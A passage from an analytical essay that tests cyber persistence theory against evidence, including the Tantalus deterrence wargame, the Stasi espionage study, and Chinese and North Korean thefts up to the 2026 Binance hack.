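The dataset also leaves out some of the incidents that would matter most for accumulation. It covers only states that are active rivals, so it would miss a North Korean theft from a bank in a country that is not a rival. It also relies on public reports, and *Wargames as Data* (Reddie, Booth and colleagues, 2023) warns that public records may overrepresent attacks by unsophisticated hackers, because sophisticated state operations are more likely to stay secret. This is a bigger problem for a theory about gains that victims overlook than for one about coercion, where the victim has to know about the threat.

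Newer datasets have a similar limitation. The European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC) also treats the single incident as its main unit, according to the description of its *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents*. Bendiek, Hemmelskamp and Rottinger (2026) used EuRepoC data in *Cyber Activity Balance 2025* to study attacks on the European Union. The number of operations fell from 211 in 2024 to 179 in 2025, and their average intensity fell slightly, but the number of affected targets rose from 357 to 388. The researchers interpret this as a sign of "growing cumulative and spill-over effects".

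The spillover is real, because hackers who break into one supplier can reach many of its customers. But this doesn't show that the effects accumulate, since all 388 targets could have recovered before the next attack. I also find it hard to see which numbers would have led to the opposite conclusion, given that operations became both fewer and milder. The claim of cumulative effects can't be falsified in practice unless analysts specify beforehand what a lack of accumulation would look like.

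### What the Tantalus wargame shows about deterrence

Cyber persistence theory depends partly on the premise that deterrence fails below the threshold of armed attack. A paper from the Institute for Defense Analyses, where Fischerkeller works, recommends using deterrence in "militarized crises and armed conflict" but not in the competition short of them. The premise is hard to test against history because, when an attack doesn't happen, outsiders usually can't tell whether a threat prevented it or nobody had planned it.

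Booth and Reddie (2026), in *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?*, describe an online wargame, Tantalus, that gets around this problem. Three players each lead an imaginary country and try to build up its mining, infrastructure and manufacturing. They can invest at home, spy, or attack each other by conventional, cyber or nuclear means. As Sandia LabNews explains in *Researchers develop tantalizing method to study cyberdeterrence*, a game lasts 12 to 18 rounds, and each round has four phases:

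1. **Planning:** players choose an action.
2. **Threats:** players can threaten each other.
3. **Revision:** players whose plans match a threat can change them.
4. **Execution:** the actions take place.

Suppose Purple plans a cyberattack on Green's factories, receives a threat from Green and decides to invest at home instead. An ordinary wargame would record only the investment. Tantalus also records the abandoned attack, so researchers can see that deterrence worked. A player who changed plans for some other reason would look deterred too, but such changes should affect planned cyberattacks and conventional attacks about equally.

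Across 394 games with 1,090 players, threats were as likely to deter a cyber operation as a conventional attack. Threats of cyber retaliation worked less well than threats of nuclear retaliation. Players also tried to deter cyber operations far less often than conventional attacks, apparently because they regarded hacking as inevitable. Booth and Reddie conclude that states are failing to use a tool that works.

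The result counts against a blanket claim that deterrence fails in cyberspace. If people ignored threats whenever the planned attack was a cyberattack, the game should have shown it. But the persistence theorists also have other reasons for their view, arguing that governments can't draw a clear line, can't foresee every act they would need to forbid, and can't credibly threaten penalties that outweigh the gains.

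The game Tantalus has much of what they say is missing. Players choose from a limited set of actions, so they can specify which actions a threat forbids. Making a threat uses up resources, and a player who carries out an ignored threat gets a bonus for the counterattack (Kelvin, Goldblum and colleagues, 2022, *Contextualizing and Characterizing Cyber Deterrence*, a poster about the game's design). Both rules make threats more believable. The game also hides who launched some attacks, but only for a few rounds, whereas a real victim may never find out.

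The theorists can therefore keep a narrower premise, that the conditions for deterrence seldom hold in real cyber conflict. This premise is more plausible, but it weakens their case that the structure of cyberspace rules out deterrence, because governments can change some of these conditions. For instance, governments could state their limits more clearly or agree on penalties in advance. China's reduction in commercial theft after pressure from the Obama administration suggests that the conditions sometimes hold outside a game.

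There are other reasons for caution. Players chose when to make threats, so they may have threatened would-be hackers mainly when they expected it to work. The finding also only compares deterrence of cyberattacks with deterrence of conventional attacks. If threats stopped one attack in ten of each kind, deterrence would be equally likely to work against both but not very useful. The attacks in the game damage a rival's economy, while the persistence theorists worry most about theft. The players were also members of the public who risked only losing a game. Booth and Reddie acknowledge that real policymakers might act differently, though they point out that the alternative may be no data.

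A wargame would be even less useful for testing whether gains accumulate. Its designer would have to decide how much a stolen design is worth and how quickly it loses value. Those are the facts in dispute, so the designer's assumptions would determine the result.

### Comparing targeted and untargeted industries

If stolen designs shift economic power, industries that receive them should advance faster than similar industries that don't. Researchers could list Chinese industries, find the first known theft of foreign designs useful to each, and compare productivity, exports and product quality before and after the theft. The next section discusses a similar comparison that economists have already made using the files of the Stasi, East Germany's secret police.

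Some of the data needed for a test exists. *The University of Maryland's Cyber Events Database 2.0*, by Harry, Entrikin and Lucyshyn, describes a collection of 16,382 events since 2014. The database gives the victim's industry where available, and since 2025 it has recorded whether hackers took intellectual property. Criminal charges and company disclosures could help with earlier years.

Suppose that over ten years China's share of world exports rose by 12 percentage points in the targeted industries and by 10 points in comparable industries that hackers did not target. The best estimate of the effect of theft would then be 2 points. An analyst who looked only at the targeted industries might attribute all 12 points to theft.

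Finding comparable industries is difficult. A government probably steals most for the industries it also subsidizes, so the comparison group should consist of industries with similar support. Some supposedly untargeted industries will also have received stolen designs without the theft being detected, which would make the measured difference between the groups too small. The Maryland database can't be used to identify these thefts, because its researchers include only events with an identifiable victim and a discernible effect. An intelligence agency could repeat the comparison with its classified records and publish only the result.

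If the targeted industries did no better after ten years, that would count against the theory, provided the study was precise enough to have detected a gain of, say, 2 points. Theorists could still argue that theft harmed the victims without helping the thief. Researchers should therefore run the same comparison on the victims' industries, where a second null result would be hard to explain away.

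### Studying a group before and after a disruption

A before-and-after study could test part of the prescription by showing whether disrupting hackers has lasting effects. It would need an operation with a known date, such as the British National Crime Agency's action against LockBit. Researchers could count the group's victims and estimate its income for the two years before the operation and the two years after, then compare the changes with those in similar groups that the police left alone. They would also have to follow the group's members, because the attacks could continue if they joined another gang.

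For state-backed groups, the study would have to last long enough to cover several campaigns. The average campaign lasts 137 days, so three quiet months may just be the gap between two of them. Authorities also tend to act when a group is unusually active, and a group at its peak will often slow down anyway, so a decline after they act may not be a result of what they did.

The evidence would count against the theory if disrupted groups regularly recovered within a few months or others replaced them, and if repeated operations didn't make the interruptions any longer. Success against a criminal gang would be weaker evidence that the theory holds for an intelligence service, whose staff are paid by a government.

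The two sides would also have to agree on a measure of success. Healey and Snyder expect success to show up as fewer or less severe attacks, and Healey has been asking for explicit criteria since 2018. The persistence theorists wrote in The National Interest that their goal is "to preclude strategic consequences, not shape mindsets". By that standard, the strategy could succeed even if rivals attacked as often as before, as long as they gained less. The standard is reasonable, but no operation can fail it unless someone first defines "strategic consequences", perhaps as the amount of money stolen or the number of days essential services were down. Supporters of deterrence need a similar standard, since Hurel and Mott find it unclear whether deterrence has reduced the frequency, scale or severity of attacks on critical infrastructure.

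### Registering forecasts in advance

Forecasts with deadlines would stop either side from postponing the verdict forever. Persistence theorists and skeptics could take a fixed list of hacks known by the end of 2026 and publish probabilities for what will follow. For example, they might estimate the chance that a Chinese company will export a competitor to a particular foreign turbine, whose design was stolen, by the end of 2031. They would need to compare each such product with a similar one that had no known theft, because otherwise they would mostly be predicting how fast Chinese industry grows.

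A common way to grade such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose a theorist gives the turbine a 70 percent chance and a skeptic gives it 30 percent. If the company exports one, the theorist scores 0.09 and the skeptic 0.49. If it doesn't, they swap scores. One question would prove little, but a clear difference over a hundred would be informative. The theory would lose support if the stolen products did no better than their matches, or if its supporters consistently scored worse than the skeptics.

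The questions would have to specify the source of the data and how it is collected. In January 2025, for instance, the Maryland researchers began monitoring far more foreign news. The American share of recorded events fell from 48.8 percent before the change to 36.9 percent after it, which Harry and colleagues attribute mainly to better coverage of other countries. A prediction that hackers would turn away from American targets would therefore have seemed correct mainly because the data collection had changed.

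## Whether stolen secrets have shifted power between states

States stole secrets long before they had computers, and historians have had decades to work out how much some of the older thefts mattered. That makes these cases a good place to test whether theft can shift power between states. For each one, I ask what the state stole, how it used it, how long the gain lasted and what would have happened without the theft.

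### Soviet spies and the atomic bomb

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked on the American atomic bomb at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was essentially a copy of the American one.

The stolen American bomb design was only a small part of what the Soviet Union needed. The country still had to find uranium and build the reactors and chemical plants to turn it into plutonium, which took hundreds of thousands of workers, many of them prisoners. Soviet physicists checked the stolen data themselves, partly because it might have been a trick. They thought they could build a better bomb, but copied the American one first because they knew it would work.

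The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), estimated that espionage saved the Soviet Union one or two years in building the atomic bomb. In 1951 a committee of the US Congress put the saving at 18 months or more. Holloway's estimate implies that the Soviet Union would have had a bomb by about 1951 without spies, since it had good physicists and a government willing to make almost any sacrifice. It had also learned one of the most valuable secrets without spying, when Hiroshima proved that such a bomb worked.

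The stolen design didn't stay valuable for long, because Soviet physicists tested a lighter and more powerful one of their own in 1951. But without the theft, the American monopoly would probably have lasted past the start of the Korean War in June 1950. Some historians think the bomb made Stalin more willing to approve the North Korean invasion, while others put more weight on the communist victory in China. If the first group is right, getting the bomb a year or two earlier had very large consequences.

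### Codebreaking in the Second World War

Allied codebreakers stole information continuously for years, so their work resembles a cyber campaign more than the theft of a single design does. The British center at Bletchley Park read much of the traffic that German forces enciphered with Enigma machines. The Royal Navy used the decrypted messages to steer convoys away from waiting submarines, and generals used them to plan battles.

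The Allied codebreakers repeatedly lost access and had to regain it. In February 1942 the German submarine fleet in the Atlantic adopted a more complex Enigma machine, and the Allies couldn't read its messages for about ten months. Sinkings rose, though partly because shipping off the American coast was poorly protected. Meanwhile, German codebreakers were reading the Allies' convoy code, so the two sides' gains partly canceled out, as the skeptics' view of an intelligence contest might suggest. The Allies widened their lead in mid-1943 by replacing that code, a purely defensive measure.

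Harry Hinsley, who worked at Bletchley Park and later led the official history of British wartime intelligence, estimated that codebreaking shortened the war in Europe by at least two years and probably four. He reasoned that without it the Allies would have lost far more ships and couldn't have invaded France until 1946 or later.

That estimate is hard to accept as it stands. The United States had atomic bombs by August 1945, and the Soviet army was destroying most of Germany's forces without depending much on British decrypts. The Allies would also have made up for some of the lost information with more escort ships and long-range aircraft. John Keegan, in *Intelligence in War* (2003), argued that intelligence mattered less than that, because knowing the enemy's plan helps only those strong enough to stop it. The British commander on Crete lost the island in May 1941 even though he had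 learned a good deal about the German airborne landing from decrypts beforehand.

Ending the war even a few months sooner would have been a huge gain, because it was killing thousands of people a day. But the codebreakers' work was so valuable because Allied forces were already fighting and could often act on a message within days. A state that reads its rival's messages in peacetime has fewer ways to use them.

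### What the Stasi's files show about industrial espionage

The best measurement of how stolen secrets affect an economy comes from East Germany. The Stasi had a large network of informants in West Germany, many of them mid-ranking engineers, and its database of the information they sent survived the fall of the Berlin Wall by luck. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) uses the database to estimate the economic return to the spying. A longer draft with the same title (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017) gives more detail on some points.

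The study has roughly the design that the previous section proposed for Chinese industries. It covers 151,627 pieces of information and 16 sectors of the East German economy, according to the American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020). The Stasi had tagged each item with keywords such as "microelectronics", which the two economists used to match items to sectors. They then tested whether sectors that had received more information, relative to their output, narrowed the productivity gap with their West German counterparts over the next three years. Their measure was total factor productivity, which is how much a sector produces from a given amount of labor and equipment.

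Glitz and Meyersson estimate that the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War without the spying. In the draft's figures, East German productivity was about 35 percent of the West German level in 1989, so the estimate implies that it would otherwise have been about 30 percent. The 13.3 percent is therefore a change in the ratio, not the share of the gap that espionage closed. The American Economic Association puts the total return at roughly 10 billion euros a year. The spying was also cheap, with an annual operating budget of 17.5 million East German marks and 13.5 million West German ones, according to the last head of East Germany's foreign intelligence service, though that probably leaves out much of the cost.

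One worry is that the Stasi may have spied most on sectors where it expected East Germany to catch up or fall behind anyway. To address this, Glitz and Meyersson first looked only at information from informants already in place in 1970, before anyone could have known which sectors would matter later. They then looked at what happened after productive informants stopped reporting, often because they had retired or lost their jobs. Both methods gave somewhat larger effects than the main one. They also found that the spying had no clear effect on the gaps between West Germany and 18 other developed countries, which never saw the stolen information.

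The effect's existence is more certain than its size. On the same measure, the 2017 draft's estimate comes to about 6 percent, less than half the published figure, so the estimated size depends a good deal on how one does the analysis.

Most of the information was probably useless. The Stasi graded about 40 percent of it, and gave the top grade, "very valuable", to only 2.8 percent of the graded items. These few items accounted for most of the effect. Items with the most common grade, "average value", had no measurable effect. The grades weren't perfect, since items with low grades seemed to help a little too. The result still counts against the idea that small thefts matter because they add up. Large-scale theft may instead matter because it gives a state more chances to find something valuable.

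The draft's figures also imply that about half of any one-time gain in East German productivity disappeared within three years, although statistical methods of this kind tend to exaggerate the loss. In the apple thief model, this would be a net loss of about 2 percent a month after reinvestment, so the advantage would level off. China's economy is far more dynamic than East Germany's was, so its gains might fade more slowly or even compound.

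Espionage helped East Germany most in sectors where it was already close to the West German level, presumably because its engineers could understand what they received. The Stasi targeted computers and electronics more than any other sector, but East Germany was far behind there, and West Germany's lead still grew. By the draft's figures, West German productivity in that sector was 4.8 times East Germany's in 1972 and 5.2 times in 1989, and would have reached about 6.6 times without the spying.

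The espionage reduced East Germany's own research. Sectors that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents. In the draft's simulation, East Germany would have done more research of its own without espionage, which would have made up for about a quarter of the loss from not spying. The historian Kristie Macrakis considered the program a failure, partly because the secrecy of spying clashed with the openness that science needs. Glitz and Meyersson found the same harm to domestic research but concluded that the program was a success overall.

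West German productivity growth didn't suffer measurably, probably because East and West German companies hardly competed in the same markets. A Chinese company that sells a copied product to its victim's customers could do more harm.

The Stasi gave East Germany a strategic advantage by Harknett and Smeets's definition, because it changed the relative power of two states. The advantage didn't come close to saving East Germany, which collapsed and joined West Germany in 1990.

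### Can China copy a stealth fighter?

The theft of data about American stealth fighters is the most debated case from the internet age. The Aviationist's *Let's Talk About Reports That China Used Stolen U.S. Military Technology* (2023) quotes an account of Chinese intrusions in 2007, 2009 and 2011. According to Sandboxx's *The man who stole America's stealth fighter secrets for China*, hackers stole several terabytes of data on one aircraft's design and systems and encrypted it as they took it, so Pentagon officials struggled to work out what was missing. Su Bin, a Chinese businessman who later pleaded guilty to helping the hackers, wrote in 2011 that data on the F-22 and F-35 would let China "stand easily on the giant's shoulders".

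Gilli and Gilli (2018), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argued that weapons have become so much more complex since the late 19th century that the best ones are now harder to imitate, even though information travels more easily. Before the First World War, Germany could build battleships comparable to Britain's within a few years. A stealth fighter depends on many thousands of parts and a great deal of software, and small errors can ruin it. For example, a few loose fasteners on its skin can make it visible to radar.

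Their second argument is that engineers don't write everything down. *Is China's Cyberespionage a Military Game-Changer*, in The Washington Post, describes how the United States lost the ability to make a material code-named Fogbank, which it needed to refurbish its Trident missile warheads. The people who knew how to make it had retired or moved on, and relearning the process took $69 million and more than a decade. A hacker who had copied every file on Fogbank would have had the same problem and less help in solving it.

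A thief also needs laboratories, test ranges and specialists to make sense of stolen plans. The Soviet Union obtained plans for Concorde, the Anglo-French supersonic airliner, but lacked the metallurgy to use them properly. Its own supersonic airliner, the Tu-144, looked much like Concorde but carried passengers for only about seven months.

The history of stealth supports Gilli and Gilli's argument fairly well. As they note in The Diplomat's *China’s Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), a Soviet physicist published the theory of how to reduce radar reflections in 1962. American engineering professors published further insights from the 1980s on, and Russia and China examined an American stealth plane that came down in Serbia in the 1990s. Nobody had matched the F-22 by 2019, so a lack of information can't have been the only obstacle.

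Robert Farley, a political scientist, replied that this sets the bar too high. He argued that China might be some 20 years behind the United States in stealth but was ahead of every other country, including some that had started with much stronger industries. He credited theft, heavy state investment and legal access to foreign technology. Gilli and Gilli answered that second place may be worth little, because a fighter that radar can detect slightly too soon may lose to a stealthier one.

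Farley's comparison is also weak evidence about how much the theft helped China. Many European countries and Japan could buy the F-35 from the United States, so they had much less reason to build a stealth fighter themselves. China may have done better than they did because it tried harder.

In *Cyber campaigns and strategic outcomes*, Harknett and Smeets reply differently, pointing out that Gilli and Gilli accept that China gained something from the theft, including a design that reflects less radar from the front. Much of what China steals is also simpler than a fighter. China may not even want to copy the F-35, since knowing its limits could help China design weapons against it or overwhelm it with many cheaper weapons. They compare this to the English longbowmen who beat the French cavalry at Agincourt.

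The argument about designing around the F-35 is the strongest of these, because a country may need to find only one weakness to shoot a plane down but has to get nearly everything right to copy it. However, Lockheed Martin redesigned some of the systems that the theft exposed, and no public evidence shows how much information about the others helped Chinese air defenses.

Since 2019, China has overcome some of the problems that Gilli and Gilli described. They wrote that its air power would "remain severely limited" without reliable engines of its own. Newdick's *How Many J-20 Mighty Dragon Fighters Does China Actually Have* (2026) reports that China's main stealth fighter, the J-20, now has Chinese engines instead of Russian ones, and quotes one analyst's estimate that China's air force had received about 500 of the jets by mid-2026. The US Air Force has 185 F-22s. RUSI's *The Evolution of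 Russian and Chinese Air Power Threats* puts J-20 production at about 120 a year, up from 20 in 2020, and judges that Chinese air power now poses a "fundamentally different level of threat" to American dominance.

This counts against the expectation that China would stay far behind, but it doesn't refute the argument about theft. China got here after many years of developing engines, building factories and training crews, as Gilli and Gilli said it would have to. The J-20 first appeared on a runway in late 2010, so data from the 2011 intrusion can't account for its basic shape, though it might have improved later versions. I know of no careful public estimate of how much time the theft saved China, comparable to Holloway's for the Soviet bomb. A few months and a few years both seem possible to me.

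### The personnel records of 22 million Americans

China's theft from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) covered almost 22 million records of current and former government employees, including 5.6 million people's fingerprints. Harknett and Smeets report that the hackers also accessed security clearance forms, which ask about drug use, drinking and debts. In 2015 an expert witness named Costello told Congress that China would probably use the data as a framework for picking targets and interpreting new intelligence, since the records couldn't be updated.

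Much less is known about how China used the records than about what it took. I know of no public case in which China used them for blackmail, the use people most often fear. The evidence is better for counterintelligence. The Washington Post reported in 2015 that the CIA had withdrawn officers from the US embassy in Beijing as a precaution. The stolen files covered State Department employees but not CIA employees, so a supposed diplomat who was missing from them might be a spy. In 2020 Zach Dorfman reported in Foreign Policy that Chinese intelligence had begun to identify undercover CIA officers in Africa and Europe remarkably quickly, and that US officials suspected it was using stolen data.

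If so, the theft mattered a lot to the two intelligence services. It harmed the United States even if China never used the files, because the CIA had to act as though it might. The fingerprints will stay useful for decades, but the other information becomes less useful as people retire or change jobs, and the files contain nothing about anyone hired later. It's also hard to say how much China would have learned anyway from travel records, phones and its own agents. An advantage in finding spies is a real gain, but it would shift power between the two countries only if it changed a decision or the course of a conflict.

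### Salt Typhoon

Salt Typhoon is a Chinese government-backed hacking group that broke into telephone and internet companies. According to SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026), it compromised hundreds of companies, including AT&T and Verizon, to get phone records and intelligence on senior US officials. In late 2024 the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency said the hackers had stolen many customers' call records and the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. The hackers had also copied some information about court-ordered wiretaps, which could be especially useful because a list of the phones the FBI is tapping might show China which of its spies the FBI has found.

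T-Mobile limited the damage by noticing the intruders early. After months of looking for suspicious activity, its head of cybersecurity and three colleagues went to a data center near Seattle in 2024 and cut the cable of a compromised machine. Other companies were less lucky or less careful. Gallagher (2026), in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*, reports that the US government heard four years ago that weaknesses in the country's telecom networks had created a "perilous" situation.

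Some possible ways into US networks remained open in 2026. *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a House investigation which found that three Chinese state-owned companies still had equipment, data center space and network connections in the United States, and that one of their networks appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon's servers. In *US Congress 'Salt Typhoon' report politicizes cybersecurity, lacks technical evidence* (Chen, 2026), a story in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Chinese experts answered that the report misunderstands how global communications work. They have a point about the routes, since hackers' traffic crossing a company's network doesn't show that the company helped them, but this doesn't settle who the hackers were.

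Salt Typhoon resembles the wartime codebreaking more than the other cases do, because it gave China continuing access to other people's communications. But the United States and China aren't at war, and no public evidence shows that China made any decision differently because of what it learned. Such evidence might take decades to appear. The British government kept Bletchley Park's work secret until the 1970s, so a historian writing in 1960 would have badly underestimated its importance. For now, Salt Typhoon shows that China can collect information on an enormous scale, but not that doing so has shifted power.

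### When theft made a difference

| Case | What the thief got | Main use | How long the gain lasted | Likely result without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet atomic espionage | Bomb design | Copied it at huge expense | About two years after the first test | A bomb one or two years later |
| Allied codebreaking | German military messages | Rerouted convoys, planned battles | Until the next change of cipher | A longer war, but historians dispute how much |
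| Stasi | 151,627 items on Western technology | Improved East German industry | Perhaps half gone in three years | Relative productivity 13.3% lower |
| Stealth fighters | Terabytes of technical data | Perhaps shaping and air defenses | Until the designs change | Unknown |
| OPM | Almost 22 million records | Probably finding spies | Years to decades | Unknown |
| Salt Typhoon | Call records and some messages | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

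The older cases show that theft can shift power between states. But they are a biased sample, like the famous cyber campaigns, because people mostly forget the spies who achieved nothing. The Stasi study avoids most of this problem because it counts useless information as well as useful information.

Stolen secrets most helped states that could almost do the work without them. Soviet physicists could check and improve the stolen bomb design, and the Stasi's information helped most in sectors that were already close to West Germany's level. Gilli and Gilli also think stolen data is most valuable to a country that is "almost there". Each theft of American secrets could therefore help China more as its industry improves, at least until China is ahead and has less to steal.

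For stolen secrets to shift power, information also had to be what the thief lacked. A bomb design is not much use to a country without plutonium. The thief then needed an organization that could get the information to the right people. The Stasi had a department to evaluate what came in, and The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth* (2017) describes how administrators routed it across the East German economy. Bletchley Park had similar arrangements for getting decrypts to commanders.

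Timing made the biggest difference to whether a theft shifted power between states. A year's head start on the atomic bomb might have affected whether a war began, whereas the same lead on a better washing machine is only worth some money. The strategic value of a theft is hard to judge when it happens because it depends on later events.

None of the older cases shows gains that kept compounding. The bomb design soon became obsolete, the codebreakers had to keep breaking new ciphers, and the Stasi's gains faded. All three fit both the skeptics' expectation that an advantage levels off unless the thief keeps working to maintain it and the critics' claim that a state that does so can stay better off than it would otherwise have been.

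### Why terabytes and dollars don't measure power

The size of a stolen file has little to do with its value. A day's Enigma settings fit on a slip of paper, while a few terabytes could be years of security camera footage from a parking lot. Yet American officials often describe Chinese hacking by how much data was stolen. Hackers took up to 20 terabytes from a Pentagon network by 2006, and they reportedly took over 50 terabytes about stealth fighters, radars, missiles and engines in the 15 years before 2019.

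Dollar figures can measure several different things, so they are less meaningful than they look. Suppose a company spends $1 billion developing an engine, and a foreign rival steals the plans. The rival might save $50 million, because it still has to work out how to make the parts, and the company might lose $10 million in sales. One could value the theft at $1 billion, $50 million or $10 million. The first figure is the most striking but the least useful for judging a shift in power, because the company still has its engine.

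Any estimate of how stolen secrets shift power has to treat the thief's gain and the victim's loss separately, because the two can differ. Keith Alexander, a former head of the National Security Agency, warned that cyberespionage could lead to "the greatest transfer of wealth in history", but "transfer" suggests that the thief gains whatever the victim loses. In the Stasi's case, the thief gained a lot while the victim lost almost nothing measurable. After the OPM breach, the United States may have lost more than China gained, if the CIA withdrew officers whom China would never have identified.

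## What repeated theft of money and disruption have achieved

North Korea's thefts of money are much easier to value than China's thefts of aircraft designs, because a stolen dollar is worth about a dollar to the thief. Russia's cyberattacks on Ukraine before the 2022 invasion are a test of whether years of disruption can weaken a country.

### From Bangladesh to Binance

North Korea's hackers first became notorious for robbing banks. In February 2016 they got into the computers of Bangladesh's central bank and used SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment orders, to ask the Federal Reserve Bank of New York for almost $1 billion. The New York Fed held back most of the orders, but $81 million reached the Philippines, where much of it disappeared into casinos.

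The hackers then turned increasingly to cryptocurrency exchanges, companies where people buy, sell and store digital currencies such as bitcoin. Nobody can reverse a bitcoin transfer the way a bank can sometimes cancel a suspicious payment.

Estimates of how much North Korea has stolen have grown quickly. In 2019 a UN panel of experts put the amount taken from banks and exchanges at up to $2 billion. In 2024 the panel said it was investigating 58 suspected attacks on cryptocurrency companies between 2017 and 2023, worth about $3 billion. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the tracing company Chainalysis now attributes more than $13 billion in losses from 2021 through 2026 to suspected North Korean hacks. These periods overlap, so the figures can't be added together.

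The two largest thefts are recent. In one of them, in February 2025, hackers stole about $1.4 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange in Dubai. They broke into the computer of a programmer who worked on Bybit's wallet software, then altered the page where Bybit's staff approved transfers, so the staff thought they were approving a routine payment. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, its name for a North Korean hacking operation.

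Around October 29, 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, and the FBI blamed TraderTraitor again. Binance shut down for several days. It first traced the theft to an engineer's laptop, then found other points of entry. The hackers' tools had erased themselves and many of their traces.

Binance alone accounts for nearly half of Chainalysis's six-year total. North Korea's gains have accumulated, but a few enormous thefts contributed more than all the small ones, much as a few "very valuable" items accounted for most of the benefit of the Stasi's spying. The smaller thefts may still have made the larger ones possible by giving the hackers practice and paying their wages. Chainalysis found that the average loss per attack rose from $50 million in 2021 to $185 million in 2026. That fits this explanation, although exchanges also hold more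 money than they used to.

### How much of the money North Korea keeps

The thieves have to exchange stolen cryptocurrency for ordinary money, because few sellers of missile parts will accept coins that the FBI has put on a public list. Every transfer appears on a blockchain, which is a public record, so they try to move the coins faster than investigators can follow. Within days of the Binance theft, they had used about 12,000 wallets and 40,000 transactions, shifting funds to a new wallet every 25 seconds. A co-founder of Elliptic, another tracing company, thought that a program under human supervision was doing this, rather than an AI agent.

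According to the Justice Department's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026), the US government had still helped to freeze, seize or return over $2.9 billion by November 23, nearly half of what the hackers took. It was asking a court to order the forfeiture of $1.1 billion of that. A year earlier, the Justice Department had announced forfeiture actions for just over $15 million in cryptocurrency that North Korean hackers had stolen.

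After the Bybit theft, by contrast, the company's chief executive said that investigators had frozen less than 4 percent of the money within two months, and that about 28 percent had become untraceable. Less was probably frozen because nearly everything the hackers took from Bybit was ether, a currency with no issuer that can block a transfer, or tokens tied to it. The Binance haul included a lot of stablecoins, digital tokens that private companies issue, keep at a fixed value, usually a dollar, and can freeze. Tether, the largest issuer, froze some of the stolen coins 37 minutes after they arrived in the thieves' wallets, and its rival Circle blocked $823 million. The high rate of freezing may not last if thieves learn to take bitcoin and ether first.

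Freezing money also doesn't return it to its owner. The Korea Daily's *Binance hack recovery* (2026) reported on December 2 that Binance had recovered $28 million, less than half a percent of its loss. Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026), citing Elliptic's figures, says that another $2.35 billion was still in wallets linked to the theft on November 20, and that Elliptic saw few signs that the thieves had converted much of the stolen money to cash. That leaves about $1.2 billion neither frozen nor in those wallets.

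North Korea may no longer own all of this money. Michael Barnhart, a researcher who has followed its hackers for years, told Greig that TraderTraitor quickly hands stolen coins to Chinese money launderers for a lump sum or a percentage. If so, the launderers bear much of the loss when someone freezes the coins later. North Korea would still lose money in the long run, because launderers who lose money on one batch will offer less for the next. But it's hard to see how even large criminal networks could pay up front for billions of dollars in coins, so Barnhart's account probably fits the ordinary thefts better than this one. Nobody has published a reliable figure for the launderers' cut.

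### What the money is worth to North Korea

North Korea publishes few economic statistics, so outsiders estimate its national income. South Korea's central bank put it at about 44 trillion won in 2024, or a little over $30 billion, and UN estimates are considerably lower. Chainalysis counted about $2 billion in thefts in 2025, which would be around 6 percent of the South Korean figure. The Binance theft comes to about a fifth of a year's income, or a tenth if North Korea never gets the frozen part.

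The thefts are even larger relative to the country's foreign trade. North Korea can pay its soldiers and miners in its own currency, but it needs foreign money to buy machine tools or electronics abroad. UN sanctions in 2016 and 2017 banned most of its exports. South Korea's trade agency estimates that North Korean exports fell from $2.8 billion in 2016 to about $240 million in 2018, and had recovered to only $360 million by 2024. In dollar terms, a year of theft at the 2025 rate would replace most of the export revenue lost under sanctions. The comparison is rough, because exports cost money to produce and stolen coins lose value in laundering.

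*FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* (Radcliffe, 2026) reports repeated warnings from US agencies that stolen money has become a major source of funding for North Korea's military programs. The most specific figures come from the UN panel's 2024 report, in which one unnamed government said that cyberattacks brought in about half of North Korea's foreign currency, and another said that they funded 40 percent of its programs for weapons of mass destruction. Neither government showed how it reached its number. It may not matter much whether the stolen money pays for weapons directly, since spending it on fuel frees other money for weapons.

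A South Korean defense institute estimated that the 33 ballistic missiles North Korea launched in the first half of 2022 cost a total of $400 million to $650 million. At the higher estimate, $2 billion would pay for about 100 such missiles.

Without the thefts, North Korea would probably still have nuclear weapons. It first tested one in 2006, and it tested missiles that could reach the United States in 2017, before it had stolen most of the money. Its government has shown that it will let its people go hungry rather than give up the program, and since 2023 it has earned money by selling arms to Russia. The thefts more likely helped it build more weapons, sooner, and spend less of its other income on them.

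North Korea's cryptocurrency thefts are still the clearest case of small and medium-sized operations adding up, even if large ones now account for most of the money. Stolen coins are easier to use than stolen designs, and they remain usable after the victim changes its passwords. The thefts have also affected a dispute between governments. Sanctions were meant to make North Korea choose between its weapons and its foreign income, and hacking has let it keep more of both.

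### Russia's attacks on Ukraine, 2014 to 2017

From 2013 Russia wanted to stop Ukraine from moving closer to the European Union. In 2014, after protesters drove out a president who had refused an agreement with the EU, Russia seized Crimea and backed an armed rebellion in eastern Ukraine. Hacking played no part in either gain, according to Maschmeyer. He examined five hacking operations that Russia then used to weaken the rest of the country. He chose Ukraine because hackers ought to do well there, since many Ukrainian factories ran on Russian technology and Russian spies had penetrated the country's institutions. The figures in this table are his.

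| Operation | Preparation | Effect | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 3 months | Disabled computers days before a presidential vote | Within 20 hours |
| Power cut, 2015 | 19 months | 230,000 people lost electricity | 6 hours |
| Power cut, 2016 | 31 months | Part of Kyiv lost electricity | 75 minutes |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | Disabled about 500,000 computers in Ukraine | Data permanently lost |
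| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | Locked data at about 200 targets, mostly in Russia | Reversible |

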